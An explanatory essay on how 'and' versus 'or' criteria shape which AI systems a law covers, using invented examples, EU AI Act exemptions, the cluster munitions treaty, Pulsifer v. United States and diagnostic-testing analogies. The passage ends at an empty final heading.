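# Conjunctive and disjunctive criteria in rules that define which AI systems are covered

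## How a definition decides which AI systems a rule covers

A law on artificial intelligence applies only to what fits its definition, and most definitions combine several criteria. Conjunctive criteria, which lawyers also call cumulative, are joined by "and", so the law covers a system only if it meets all of them. Disjunctive criteria, also called alternative, are joined by "or", so meeting any one is enough. The choice between them affects which dangerous systems a law fails to cover and how many harmless ones it burdens.

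Take an invented AI model called Kestrel. A small company with a yearly revenue of $40 million trained it, using 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (10²⁵ is a 1 followed by 25 zeros). Kestrel can break into a well-defended computer network without human help. An equally invented law lists three criteria:

- training took more than 10²⁵ operations
- the developer's yearly revenue, including any parent company's, exceeds $100 million
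- the model can break into a well-defended network unaided

If the law joins its criteria with "or", it covers Kestrel, which meets two of them, but if it joins them with "and", it does not, because Kestrel's developer is too small. If a large software firm then bought the developer, the "and" version would cover Kestrel from the day of the sale, even though the model had not changed.

| Invented system | Over 10²⁵ operations | Revenue over $100 million | Breaks into networks | With "and" | With "or" |
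| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kestrel, before the sale | yes | no | yes | outside | covered |
| A public institute's weather model | yes | no | no | outside | covered |
| A supermarket chain's recipe chatbot | no | yes | no | outside | covered |
| A leading laboratory's newest model | yes | yes | yes | covered | covered |

Neither version works well if the aim is to prevent computer break-ins, because "and" misses Kestrel and "or" covers the recipe chatbot. A k-of-n test covers any system that meets at least k of n listed criteria. Setting k to n gives the "and" version, setting k to 1 gives the "or" version, and intermediate values fall between the two. A two-of-three test would sort these four systems correctly, though much of that is due to the choice of examples.

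### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A criterion is necessary if a system must meet it to be covered by the rule, and sufficient if meeting it is enough for the system to be covered. When a definition joins its criteria with "and", each one is necessary and only the full set is sufficient. When it joins them with "or", each one is sufficient and none is necessary. In a dispute over a conjunctive ("and") definition, the regulator has to establish every criterion, while a developer who wants to stay outside the rule only has to show that the system fails one, and can choose the one that is easiest to contest. Under a disjunctive ("or") definition, the regulator only has to establish one criterion and can choose which.

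Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, argue that a legal definition should state its necessary and sufficient conditions in plain words, so that a non-specialist can decide from the text alone whether something is covered. Their own definition of "AI model" shows how easily even a short conjunctive test can exclude something it should cover. Under their two criteria, an element belongs to the model if it is a component of the AI system and consists of trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Trained weights meet both criteria. A database that the model uses while answering can be a component, but it fails the second criterion because it wasn't trained. The architecture, which specifies how the parameters combine to turn an input into an output, also fails the second criterion. But the parameters can't compute anything without it, so Sun and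 colleagues had to add it back by a separate argument.

Drafters who fear leaving systems out tend to list alternatives. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook of legal definitions of AI, discusses a US defence statute that defines AI in five separate ways. It describes the result as a choice of comprehensiveness over precision.

### Thresholds and proxies

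Some criteria have a yes-or-no answer, while others concern a quantity and require the drafter to pick a threshold. If the threshold is 10²⁵ training operations, a model trained with 1.01 × 10²⁵ operations meets the criterion and one trained with 0.99 × 10²⁵ does not, even though no user could tell the two apart.

Often the quantity is a proxy, something measurable that the definition uses in place of the risk itself. The best-known proxy in AI policy is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the case for using it, which is that among models of a given type, training compute correlates strongly with capability and is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds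 that regulators can estimate roughly what kind of advance a planned model would be from "scaling laws", statistical regularities relating the inputs of training to the resulting performance. But it ties these advantages to a period in which scale was the main driver of progress. A proxy becomes less reliable if its correlation with the risk weakens, which can happen while the threshold in the statute stays the same.

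Compute thresholds are usually used to identify frontier models. "Frontier model" is a legal or policy label for the most capable general-purpose models, and each law defines it differently. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that this label and related official terms, such as "dual-use foundation model", are meant to describe a similar category but are not synonyms.

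A dangerous-capability trigger applies once a model can do a specified harmful thing, such as substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. Defining coverage by the dangerous ability itself instead of a proxy brings the definition much closer to its purpose, but the ability is harder to measure. Someone has to test the model, and if it fails the test, either it lacks the ability or the testers did not find a way to bring it out.

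### Models, systems, uses and companies

Criteria can also describe different objects, such as models and systems, and drafters do not always distinguish them. Sun and colleagues define a model as the trained parameters with their architecture, and a system as one or more models plus an interface to the outside world and the configuration that connects them. The difference can decide who is liable. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chat app, of producing obscene material. It attributed the fault to them rather than to the underlying model, because parts they had added at the system level had drawn out the material.

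A rule can instead cover a use, such as facial recognition by the police, whatever the underlying model, or it can cover a company. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, want frontier rules to cover large AI developers rather than particular models or their uses. A Hoover Institution paper from June 2026 criticizes calls for comprehensive regulation for conflating the application of AI within a country with the development of ever more capable systems at the global frontier. It describes rules on application as broadly feasible and rules on frontier development as much less promising.

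In the Kestrel example, operations and break-ins are facts about a model, while revenue is a fact about a company, so a sale could change whether the law covers the model. Joining the two kinds of criteria with "and" relies on the assumption that dangerous models come from big firms. That may well be true for a while, but if it stops being true, the definition will miss dangerous models from smaller firms.

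*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) divides a law's scope into what it regulates, whom it regulates, where it applies and when it starts to apply. A case has to satisfy all four conditions, so every law joins them with "and", however its technical criteria are connected. For example, a law that lists ten alternative technical criteria still does not cover a developer who is outside its territory and offers nothing there.

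### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A definition can be over-inclusive, under-inclusive, or both. It is over-inclusive when it covers systems that the rule's purpose gives no reason to cover, as with the recipe chatbot. It is under-inclusive when it leaves out systems that the purpose gives reason to cover, as with Kestrel.

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer treated these errors as part of what a rule is. He defended the strict operation of rules in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) and summarised the underlying account in an article, *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991). On this account, a rule rests on a generalization that serves some background justification. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, serves the aim of having responsible drivers, although some fifteen-year-olds would drive well and some forty-year-olds drive terribly. If officials set the age aside whenever it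 gives a bad result, it is only a rule of thumb. It becomes a rule to the extent that they treat the generalization as a reason for their decision even where it fits its justification badly, and Schauer calls such a generalization "entrenched". Some misfit therefore comes with having a rule at all, and even a definition that fits perfectly today may fail in a situation its drafters did not imagine.

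Schauer also suggested that a rule that covers too much is easier to repair than one that covers too little. Suppose a restaurant has the rule "No dogs allowed". Admitting a well-behaved guide dog narrows the rule, and few people would object. Using the same rule to turn away a bear widens it, which looks more like an official making up law. Schauer qualified the point, since it depends on how one compares wrongful uses of official power with wrongful failures to use it. The difference still matters for the choice between "and" and "or". An agency can often decline to pursue the recipe chatbot if its law covers it, but it has little basis for pursuing Kestrel if the law does not, because courts may presume that the legislature meant to exclude whatever it did not include.

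Before enactment, by contrast, lawmakers face more pressure to avoid covering too much than too little. Schuett bases the requirement that a definition not be over-inclusive on the principle of proportionality, which binds EU lawmakers and can void a regulation that goes further than its aim requires. The requirement that it not be under-inclusive rests only on the idea that regulation should be effective. Schuett therefore favours combining elements, for example in a rule for facial recognition systems that are used in law enforcement and rely on supervised learning (training on labelled examples). This reduces over-inclusion, but it also leaves out a police system that does the same job using another training method. Schuett's own analysis holds that no single technique accounts for the relevant risks, while a long list of techniques would probably cover too much.

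How closely a rule should fit its purpose is partly an economic question. Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, supplied the framework that later writers on the precision of rules adapted. Drawing loosely on it, Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, lists four things that change as a rule becomes more precise: how far people comply, how over- and under-inclusive the rule is, what it costs to write, and what it costs to apply. Diver's example is a rule for retiring airline pilots, in three versions. The first bars anyone over sixty, the second bars anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident", and the third bars anyone who falls within tables that combine age, flying hours, blood pressure, eyesight and many other factors. The age limit is easy to apply, but it grounds safe pilots and may let unsafe ones fly. The "unreasonable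 risk" version matches the rule's purpose on paper, but officials will interpret it differently from case to case. The tables may sort pilots accurately, but they are laborious to use.

AI definitions face much the same choice. A compute threshold resembles the age limit, a rule against "unacceptably dangerous models" would resemble the vague version, and a definition with many technical criteria resembles the tables. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, concludes that precision should be optimized, and that it is most useful where information is easy to obtain and the harm from different people's actions varies widely. AI models vary enormously in the harm they could do, which favours fine distinctions, but the information that is easy to obtain is about compute rather than capability, which is what matters.

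Choosing between "and" and "or" means weighing the dangerous systems a definition misses against the harmless ones it covers. Suppose that an "and" definition misses three dangerous systems and covers no harmless ones, while an "or" definition misses none and covers forty harmless ones. Let m be the harm that the law's duties would have prevented in each missed system, and w the burden of imposing those duties on each harmless one. The "or" definition is better when 3m is greater than 40w, which means m is more than about thirteen times w. People mostly disagree about the sizes of m and w rather than the inequality, and both sizes depend on what the law requires.

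### Scope and duties

A law's scope, meaning who and what it covers, is separate from the duties it imposes, so a wide scope need not mean heavy duties, though arguments about definitions often assume it does. Tomić and Štimac (2025), in *Pinning Down an Octopus*, point out that the definition of an AI system in the EU's AI Act mainly establishes jurisdiction, while the burden depends on risk tiers that range from prohibition to minimal requirements. Sun and colleagues recommend a similar division, in which the definition sets a stable outer boundary and secondary rules set the finer classes, which officials can then revise without amending the law.

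One statute could therefore use the three criteria from the Kestrel example in two ways. It might require a developer that meets any of them to register its model and report serious incidents, and one that meets all of them to pay for an outside audit before release. Kestrel and the supermarket chain would then have to register and report incidents, but neither would need an audit.

Light duties do not automatically justify a wide scope, however, because they lower m as well as w. A registration form does not prevent break-ins by itself. It is useful because it lets the regulator know that Kestrel exists. Tomić and Štimac argue that the EU law, by concentrating on high-risk applications, may under-regulate the lower tiers, where duties are light but problems such as biased data in consumer products also occur.

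A law can cover an AI system without regulating its most important behaviour. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares AI regimes in the EU, India, the United States and China. It finds that all of them regulate the data and the model, most regulate the output, and none regulates the agent, meaning software that uses a model to take actions in pursuit of a goal. Yet under Sun and colleagues' definitions an agent is clearly an AI system, so a law on AI systems should already cover agents. Both can be right if the laws cover agents but impose no duties specific to their actions. For example, a developer may have to document its training data and label its output, but have no specific duties when the agent transfers money.

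## How added requirements and exemptions shrink a category

Adding a criterion to a conjunctive definition can't make the category larger. The addition changes little if the systems that fail the new criterion were mostly excluded already, but it may leave the category almost empty if most of the systems it used to cover fail.

Elementary probability sets limits on how much added requirements can shrink a category. Suppose a definition has n criteria, and p₁, p₂, …, pₙ are the shares of all systems that meet each one.

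- The share that meets all the criteria is at most the smallest p. It is at least p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1), or zero if that number is negative.
- The share that meets at least one criterion is at least the largest p. It is at most p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ, or 1 if the sum is greater than 1.

The upper limit for "and" holds because any system that meets every criterion also meets the most demanding one. The lower limit comes from adding the shares of systems that fail each criterion (1 − p₁ for criterion 1, 1 − p₂ for criterion 2, and so on). The share that fails at least one criterion can't exceed this total, and equals it only if no system fails more than one. Subtracting the total from 1 gives the formula for the lower limit.

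When nearly all systems meet each criterion, the share that meets all of them falls within a narrow range. If 95% of systems meet each of five criteria, between 75% and 95% meet all five. If 60% meet each criterion, anywhere from 0% to 60% could meet all five, so the five percentages alone are a poor guide to the size of the category.

| Five criteria, each with a 60% share | Meet all five | Meet at least one |
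| --- | --- | --- |
| The same systems meet every criterion | 60% | 60% |
| The criteria are independent | 7.8% | 99% |
| The criteria pull apart as far as possible | 0% | 100% |

Suppose a rule has five criteria and 60% of systems meet each one. If the criteria are independent, meeting one makes a system no more or less likely to meet another. A rule that joins them with "and" then covers about 7.8% of systems (0.6⁵). A rule that joins them with "or" covers about 99%, because only about 1% of systems fail all five (0.4⁵).

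The 0% case is easy to construct. Suppose there are five systems and five criteria, A to E. System 1 fails A and B, system 2 fails B and C, system 3 fails C and D, system 4 fails D and E, and system 5 fails E and A. Three of the five systems (60%) meet each criterion, but no system meets all five. A legislature could debate these criteria one at a time, agree that each covers most of the market, and still pass a law requiring all five that covers no system.

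### Why overlap matters more than strictness

A criterion added with "and" keeps only the share of still-covered systems that meet it. If five criteria are independent and 60% of systems meet each one, the category shrinks from 60% of systems to 36%, then to 21.6%, 13% and 7.8%, losing two-fifths of what is left each time. If the same systems meet every criterion, the criteria after the first remove nothing.

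Suppose that 20 of 100 models exceed a compute threshold, and that companies with over $100 million in revenue made 30 of the 100. A drafter wants to require models to meet both criteria by joining them with "and". If those companies made 18 of the 20 models above the threshold, adding the revenue criterion removes two models from coverage. If revenue and compute are independent, it removes 14. If small companies and public institutes made all 20, it removes all of them. In all three cases 30% of models meet the revenue criterion, so a drafter who knows only that figure can't tell whether the addition will remove a few covered models or all of them. The drafter needs to know who makes the models above the threshold, and companies may deliberately change that once the law passes.

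### Criteria as tests for danger

The size of a category matters less than whether it contains the right systems. Epidemiology is useful here because doctors and vets often have to combine several imperfect tests for one disease. A test's sensitivity is the share of infected patients it flags, and its specificity is the share of uninfected patients it clears. A criterion in an AI definition is also an imperfect test, but for danger rather than infection.

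*Evaluation of Two PCR Tests for Coxiella burnetii Detection* concerns a bacterium in French dairy herds, which vets looked for in both milk from the farm's tank and dust from the barn. In a "serial" reading, which is an "and" rule, a herd counts as positive only if both tests are positive. In a "parallel" reading, which is an "or" rule, one positive result is enough. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* also gives the names "believe the negative" for "and" and "believe the positive" for "or". These names fit because one negative result is decisive under "and", while one positive result is decisive under "or".

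If the two tests err independently, the formulas are short. Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity.

| Rule | Combined sensitivity | Combined specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both tests positive ("and") | Se₁ × Se₂ | 1 − (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂) |
| Either test positive ("or") | 1 − (1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂) | Sp₁ × Sp₂ |

Now take 1,000 AI models, of which 20 are dangerous. Test 1 has a sensitivity of 0.9, test 2 has a sensitivity of 0.8, and both have a specificity of 0.9.

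| Rule | Dangerous models covered, of 20 | Harmless models covered, of 980 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both tests | 14.4 | 9.8 |
| Test 1 alone | 18 | 98 |
| Test 2 alone | 16 | 98 |
| Either test | 19.6 | 186.2 |

Requiring both tests misses more than a quarter of the dangerous models, but most of the 24 or so models it covers are dangerous. Accepting either test misses almost none of them, but it covers about 206 models, of which fewer than one in ten is dangerous. Harmless models outnumber dangerous ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms.

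Which rule is best depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to burden a harmless one. Requiring test 1 alone instead of both tests covers 3.6 more dangerous models and 88.2 more harmless ones, or about 25 harmless models for each dangerous one. Accepting either test covers another 1.6 dangerous models and another 88.2 harmless ones, or about 55 for each. If missing a dangerous model is less than 25 times as bad as burdening a harmless one, the law should require both tests. If it is more than 55 times as bad, the law should accept either. In between, the law should use test 1 alone, an option often left out of arguments about "and" versus "or".

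### When the tests make the same mistakes

*Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* assumes that tests are independent, mostly for convenience, because this simplifies the mathematics and manufacturers don't usually report how their tests depend on one another. The paper also gives a case where the assumption fails. A PCR test finds the coronavirus during an infection, but antibodies can take weeks to appear, by which time the PCR test is likely to be negative. A rule that required both tests to be positive would therefore miss many people who had caught the virus, even though each test may work well.

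More often, tests err on the same animals. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of sheep, accounts for this by including a covariance term in the formulas. The sensitivity of "and" becomes Se₁ × Se₂ plus the covariance between the tests among infected animals, while the same covariance lowers the sensitivity of "or". *Evaluation of the comparative accuracy of the complement fixation test*, on a disease of horses, concludes that positive covariance reduces what "or" gains in sensitivity and what "and" gains in specificity.

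The limits at the start of this section show how much the dependence between the two tests could matter for the 1,000 models. Requiring both tests covers between 14 and 16 of the 20 dangerous models, and accepting either covers between 18 and 20. The number of false alarms varies far more, from 0 to 98 with "and" and from 98 to 196 with "or". At one extreme, both tests flag the same 98 harmless models. "And" then produces as many false alarms as "or" and misses at least two dangerous models that "or" would catch.

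The criteria in AI definitions are probably closer to fully overlapping than to independent, at least when they all measure size in some form. A public institute's very large weather model, for example, might exceed thresholds for training compute, amount of training data and number of parameters. A rule that joined the three with "and" would still cover it. Adding a criterion about what the model can do might exclude it, because weather models tend to fail such criteria for reasons unrelated to their size.

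Serial testing can also keep costs down. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, a paper on tropical diseases, describes the usual order, which is familiar from HIV testing. A highly sensitive test comes first, followed by a highly specific one for the people it flagged. The confirmatory test can be expensive because few people need it. In the example above, test 1 flags 116 of the 1,000 models, so a regulator could reserve close examination for those 116. But serial testing misses every case that either test misses. A test with 95% sensitivity followed by one with 80% sensitivity catches 76% of cases if their errors are independent.

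A legal criterion may become less sensitive once the law is in force, because developers can redesign their models to avoid meeting it. This limits the comparison with medicine, since a cow can't change itself to pass a test.

### Exemptions are requirements in reverse

Laws also shrink categories through exemptions, where "and" and "or" have the reverse of their effects in requirements. A rule that covers a system "unless E1 or E2" covers it only if "not E1 and not E2", so each alternative exemption adds a requirement for coverage. If the law exempts only systems that meet both E1 and E2, a system that fails either one stays covered.

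| | Items joined with "and" | Items joined with "or" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding a criterion for coverage | category shrinks or stays the same | category grows or stays the same |
| Adding a condition for exemption | category grows or stays the same | category shrinks or stays the same |

Exemptions that each look small can together remove much of a category. Suppose a law has five alternative exemptions, and each is open to a tenth of the systems the law would otherwise cover. If no system qualifies for more than one exemption, 50% of those systems remain covered. If the exemptions are independent, 59% do (0.9⁵), and if the same systems qualify for all five, 90% do.

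Two laws can also cover the same models in different words. Suppose one covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations "if the developer's revenue exceeds $100 million", and another covers all models above the same threshold "except those of developers with revenue of $100 million or less". Both leave out Kestrel, the invented model from a $40 million company, although the second law sounds broader and more lenient toward small firms. The burden of proof can differ, since a law may require the developer to show that an exemption applies.

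### Five features for a weapon, one condition for an AI system

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, a treaty of 2008, has an exemption that is hard to obtain. In the United Nations text, a cluster munition is a conventional munition designed to scatter or release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. Article 2(2)(c) then excludes a munition that has all of the following features:

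- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, which disables it if it fails to explode

A bomb with nine five-kilogram submunitions that find their own targets and self-destruct but lack the self-deactivating feature is still a cluster munition, so the treaty bans it. The article says the features must avoid two dangers, indiscriminate effects over an area and unexploded submunitions. The limit on numbers and the single-target requirement address the first, and the two electronic features address the second. A weapon with only some of the features might avoid one danger but still pose the other, which is a good reason to require all five.

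A munition can also fall outside the treaty's definition without having the exemption's five features. Submunitions of 21 kilograms fall outside the main definition whatever their other features, because the 20-kilogram limit is a conjunctive criterion. Munitions for flares, smoke or electronic effects, and those designed exclusively for air defence, have separate exclusions. Justice Canada's *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act* (2014) sets out six alternative exclusions, one of which rearranges the treaty's five features as an opening condition and three numbered ones, so the number of listed items doesn't reliably show how many conditions a weapon must meet.

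Article 6(3) of the EU's AI Act takes the opposite approach. The Act puts heavier duties on "high-risk" systems, and one route into that class is an annex of uses in eight areas, such as hiring, education, policing and border control. In the European Commission's *Article 6*, an online copy of the provision, any one of four conditions can take a system with a listed use out of the class:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
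- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- it performs a task that prepares for an assessment

A system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person. So a listed system is high-risk if it profiles people *or* meets none of the four conditions.

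The treaty can require all five of its features because they are safeguards that one weapon can have at the same time. The EU's four conditions describe different kinds of minor task, and some are hard to combine. A preparatory task comes before the assessment, while improving a completed activity comes after that activity. Hardly any system could meet all four, so replacing "or" with "and" would leave the exemption nearly empty. The choice of word therefore doesn't show that the treaty's drafters were strict and the EU's were lax. The difference in strictness lies in how broadly regulators read each condition.

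The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) read the exemption conditions narrowly. A system needs to meet only one condition, even if some risk remains, and there is no separate test of whether it is dangerous. But "improving" a completed activity has three requirements, all of which must be met: a person has finished the activity, it produced a result, and the system improves that result without materially changing it. Sorting school applications by the grade applied for is a narrow procedural task, but scoring or ranking them is not. Similarly, software may scan and index visa files and check them for duplicates, but not label them as "useful" or "less useful".

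In several of the draft's examples, the classification depends on the profiling override. A system that finds departures from a company's past hiring decisions could qualify for exemption as a detector of patterns, but it is high-risk if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, because that is profiling. A customs system that rates the risk of consignments from container numbers and routes does not profile anyone, since it evaluates goods.

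Under the draft, if a provider splits a system into modules that together influence decisions about individuals, the European Commission would assess them as one system, even where a module alone would qualify for exemption. This matters for agents, because a long chain of small procedural steps can amount to a decision. In effect, the draft adds a common requirement to all four alternative conditions for exemption, that the whole arrangement must not materially influence the outcome. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), warned clients that the exemption might be narrower than many providers expect.

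The provider, though, is the first to judge whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can later reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. Yusifli's chapter on AI in the workplace traces the drafting of the article and finds that the final text has safeguards but leaves several problems unsolved. How well the safeguards work in practice is unknown, because the rules for these listed uses apply only from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

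The Commission can also add a condition if there is concrete evidence that some listed systems pose no significant risk, and it must delete one if that proves necessary to maintain protection. Because meeting any one condition exempts a system, adding a condition can only shrink the high-risk class, and deleting one can only enlarge it. The Act forbids changes that lower the overall level of protection, so any new condition must exempt only systems that did not need the rules.

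### "And" after a negative

When a list follows a negative such as "does not have", it can be unclear whether the rule requires all of the items or any of them. In *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court split six to three over the meaning of "and" in such a list.

Mark Pulsifer had pleaded guilty to distributing methamphetamine and faced a minimum sentence of 15 years. A "safety valve" lets judges go below such minimums if a defendant passes five tests. The first concerns criminal history, which American sentencing guidelines measure in points: three for a past sentence of more than 13 months, two for one between 60 days and 13 months, and one for anything shorter. The defendant passes if he "does not have":

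- (A) more than four points, not counting those from one-point offences,
- (B) a prior three-point offence, *and*
- (C) a prior two-point violent offence.

Pulsifer's two three-point offences gave him six points, so he met A and B but not C. He argued that only the combination of all three disqualified a defendant, reading the test as "not (A and B and C)", while the government argued that any one did, reading it as "not A, and not B, and not C". The choice between these readings affected eligibility for the safety valve for about a fifth of federal drug offenders. In 2021 data, about 44% would have been eligible on the government's reading and about 66% on Pulsifer's, compared with 33% under the old law.

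Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, held that grammar allows both readings. "Don't drink and drive" forbids only the combination, but a patient told not to "eat, drink, and smoke" before surgery must avoid all three. People understand these sentences because they know what is dangerous, and Kagan looked for similar help in the content of A, B and C. Pulsifer's reading made A redundant, because anyone with the three-point offence in B and the two-point offence in C has at least five points and so automatically meets A. His reading also produced odd results. Someone with five violent three-point offences and no two-point offence would be eligible, while someone with one three-point offence and one violent two-point offence would not.

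Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, thought that an ordinary reader would take "if he does not have A, B, and C" to mean "unless he has A, B, and C". Congress had used "or" in nearby paragraphs when it wanted any one item in a list to disqualify a defendant, and the government had earlier conceded that Pulsifer's reading of "and" was the most natural. Gorsuch also denied that A was redundant. Some old convictions no longer add points to a defendant's total, so a person could have a three-point offence and a two-point offence without having more than four points. Kagan answered that a conviction adding no points is not a three-point offence.

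The dispute over A concerns complete overlap, where adding a condition with "and" does not shrink the category. The majority treated such overlap as strong evidence against a reading, since Congress was unlikely to write a condition with no effect. If drafters of an AI law add a criterion that the others already imply, they could give a court a reason to interpret the whole list differently.

Suppose an AI law exempts any developer that "does not have revenue above $100 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations". Kestrel's developer has such a model but not the revenue. It is exempt if a developer must have both to lose the exemption, and covered if having either one is enough. Changing "and" to "or" might not remove the ambiguity. Kagan imagined a chef who buys broccoli if his supplier "does not have spinach, eggplant, or cauliflower", which probably means that all three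 have run out. The same chef places an order when the restaurant "does not have meat, produce, or bread", which presumably means that at least one of them has run out.

Drafters usually avoid this ambiguity by stating how many of the listed conditions must be met. The cluster munitions treaty says "all of the following characteristics", and Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act says "any of the following conditions", so neither leaves room for an argument like Pulsifer's over how many are required. Draft wording in the UN talks on autonomous weapons included "and/or", which leaves that unclear.

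## Why the cheapest requirement to avoid sets the strength of a definition

Once a law states clearly how many criteria a system must meet, a developer can work out the cheapest way to meet fewer. A design-around is a lawful change that takes a system outside the rule while keeping most of what the rule targeted. In the simplest model, a firm redesigns its product whenever that costs less than complying with the law. The cost of a redesign includes lost sales as well as engineering.

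Take an invented AI agent called Osprey, which companies hire to test their own security. An equally invented law lists three criteria, and Osprey meets all of them:

- it acts without a person approving each step (adding an approver would cost the developer $2 million)
- its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (retraining it below that line would cost $5 million)
- it can break into a well-defended network unaided (removing this ability would cost $20 million, mostly in lost sales)

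Under a k-of-n test, a developer whose product meets m criteria can avoid coverage only if the product stops meeting m − k + 1 of them, which leaves k − 1, one fewer than the test requires. The cost of avoiding coverage is therefore the total cost of the m − k + 1 criteria that are cheapest to stop meeting.

| Test | Criteria to shed | Cheapest way out | Escape cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 1 | add an approver | $2 million |
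| Two of three | 2 | add an approver and retrain | $7 million |
| Any one | 3 | make all three changes | $27 million |

If compliance costs $10 million, the developer avoids coverage under the first two tests but complies under the third, the "any" test. Osprey can still break into networks after it falls outside the first two tests. It could avoid the "any" test only by losing that ability, and the law would then have little reason to cover it.

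The formula depends on m as well as k. If Osprey had been built with a human approver, it would meet only two of the three criteria. The "all" test would never have covered it, escaping the two-of-three test would cost $5 million, and escaping the "any" test would cost $25 million.

### Cheap criteria and essential ones

Under an "all" test, escaping a definition costs only as much as avoiding its cheapest requirement, however many requirements there are. A definition with ten requirements that each cost $50 million to avoid costs $50 million to escape, while one with two requirements costs $100,000 to escape if the cheaper one can be avoided for that amount. Length matters mainly because each added requirement might be cheap to avoid. If each requirement independently has a one-in-five chance of being cheap to avoid, the chance that at least one is cheap is 36% for a list of two and 67%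 for a list of five.

Joining criteria with "or" doesn't guarantee a strong definition either. If a product meets two alternative criteria that cost $1 million and $2 million to avoid, its developer can escape the definition for $3 million, far less than the $50 million needed to escape the ten-part "all" definition.

A conjunctive definition can be hard to avoid if every element is essential to what makes the product worth buying. Suppose a law covers software that takes an image of a face, compares it with stored faces and identifies the person. A company that sells face identification can't drop any of these steps and still have a product. But if the drafter adds "on a remote server", the company can avoid the law by moving the software into the camera. If the drafter replaces "identifies the person" with "outputs the person's name", the company can avoid the law by having the software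 output a customer number.

The formula also assumes that the costs of avoiding each criterion add up, which often isn't true. Alternatives that measure the same thing add almost nothing to the cost of escape, because one change can avoid them all. Suppose a law covers a model if it exceeds a limit on training compute, training data *or* number of parameters, and that getting below any one limit alone would cost $5 million. The formula gives an escape cost of $15 million. But if training one smaller model gets below all three limits, the true cost is $5 million, the same as if the law covered only models that exceed all three.

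Avoiding one criterion can make another harder to avoid. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that a developer can cut training compute about a hundredfold by using a hundred to a thousand times more compute when the model answers questions. If a law covered models that exceed a limit on either kind of compute, the extra compute could push the model over the second limit, making the escape cost higher than the formula suggests. A more general calculation accounts for such interactions by finding the cheapest set of changes that together leave the product meeting fewer than k criteria.

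How hard it is to avoid a numerical threshold depends on how far above it a model is. A developer can bring a model trained with 1.05 × 10²⁵ operations under a limit of 10²⁵ by cutting about 5% of its training, but would have to cut 90% for a model trained with 10²⁶. Products that started slightly above the limit therefore tend to end up just below it, with nearly the same abilities.

### Strategic classification

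Computer scientists call the study of this kind of contest "strategic classification". *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) presents the standard model, a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant reads the rule and may change some features before Jury applies it, but changes can reduce Contestant's payoff. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant will turn a rejection into an acceptance if the changes needed reduce the payoff by less than 2. Jury wants its verdicts to match the truth about the *original* features. In the paper's opening example, the number of books in a home predicts how well a child does at school, so a school uses it in admissions, and parents respond by filling their attics with unread books.

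The main theorem assumes that both players know what each change costs, that Contestant always makes the best available move, and that costs are "separable", meaning that moving from state x to state y costs max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}. Roughly, each state has its own value, and a move costs the difference between the two values. Jury can then learn a nearly optimal rule efficiently from labelled examples. The rule sets a cut-off on c₂(y), where y is the state Contestant reaches, and allows for the gaming that Jury expects.

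The same idea applies to a compute threshold. Suppose models become dangerous at 10²⁵ operations, and developers can halve their training compute without losing ability and will do so to avoid the law. If the threshold is 10²⁵, models that would have used up to twice that amount escape. If it is 5 × 10²⁴, every model that would have used more than 10²⁵ stays covered, and every model that would have used less can still get out. The lower threshold sorts the models correctly, but the developers of many harmless models have to pay for a redesign. Hardt and colleagues count only Jury's accuracy, so their optimum ignores that expense. It also depends on knowing how much compute developers can save. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators allow for savings of up to about tenfold when a developer builds a new model by reusing an old one, which would require lowering the threshold in this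 example to 10²⁴.

For general cost functions, Hardt and colleagues prove that even closely approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even a locally optimal rule, one that no small change would improve, can't be found in polynomial time unless the complexity classes P and PLS are equal. These results probably matter little for legislation, because a drafter with three criteria has few combinations to compare. The harder problem is that only developers know their redesign costs.

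#### Getting out instead of getting in

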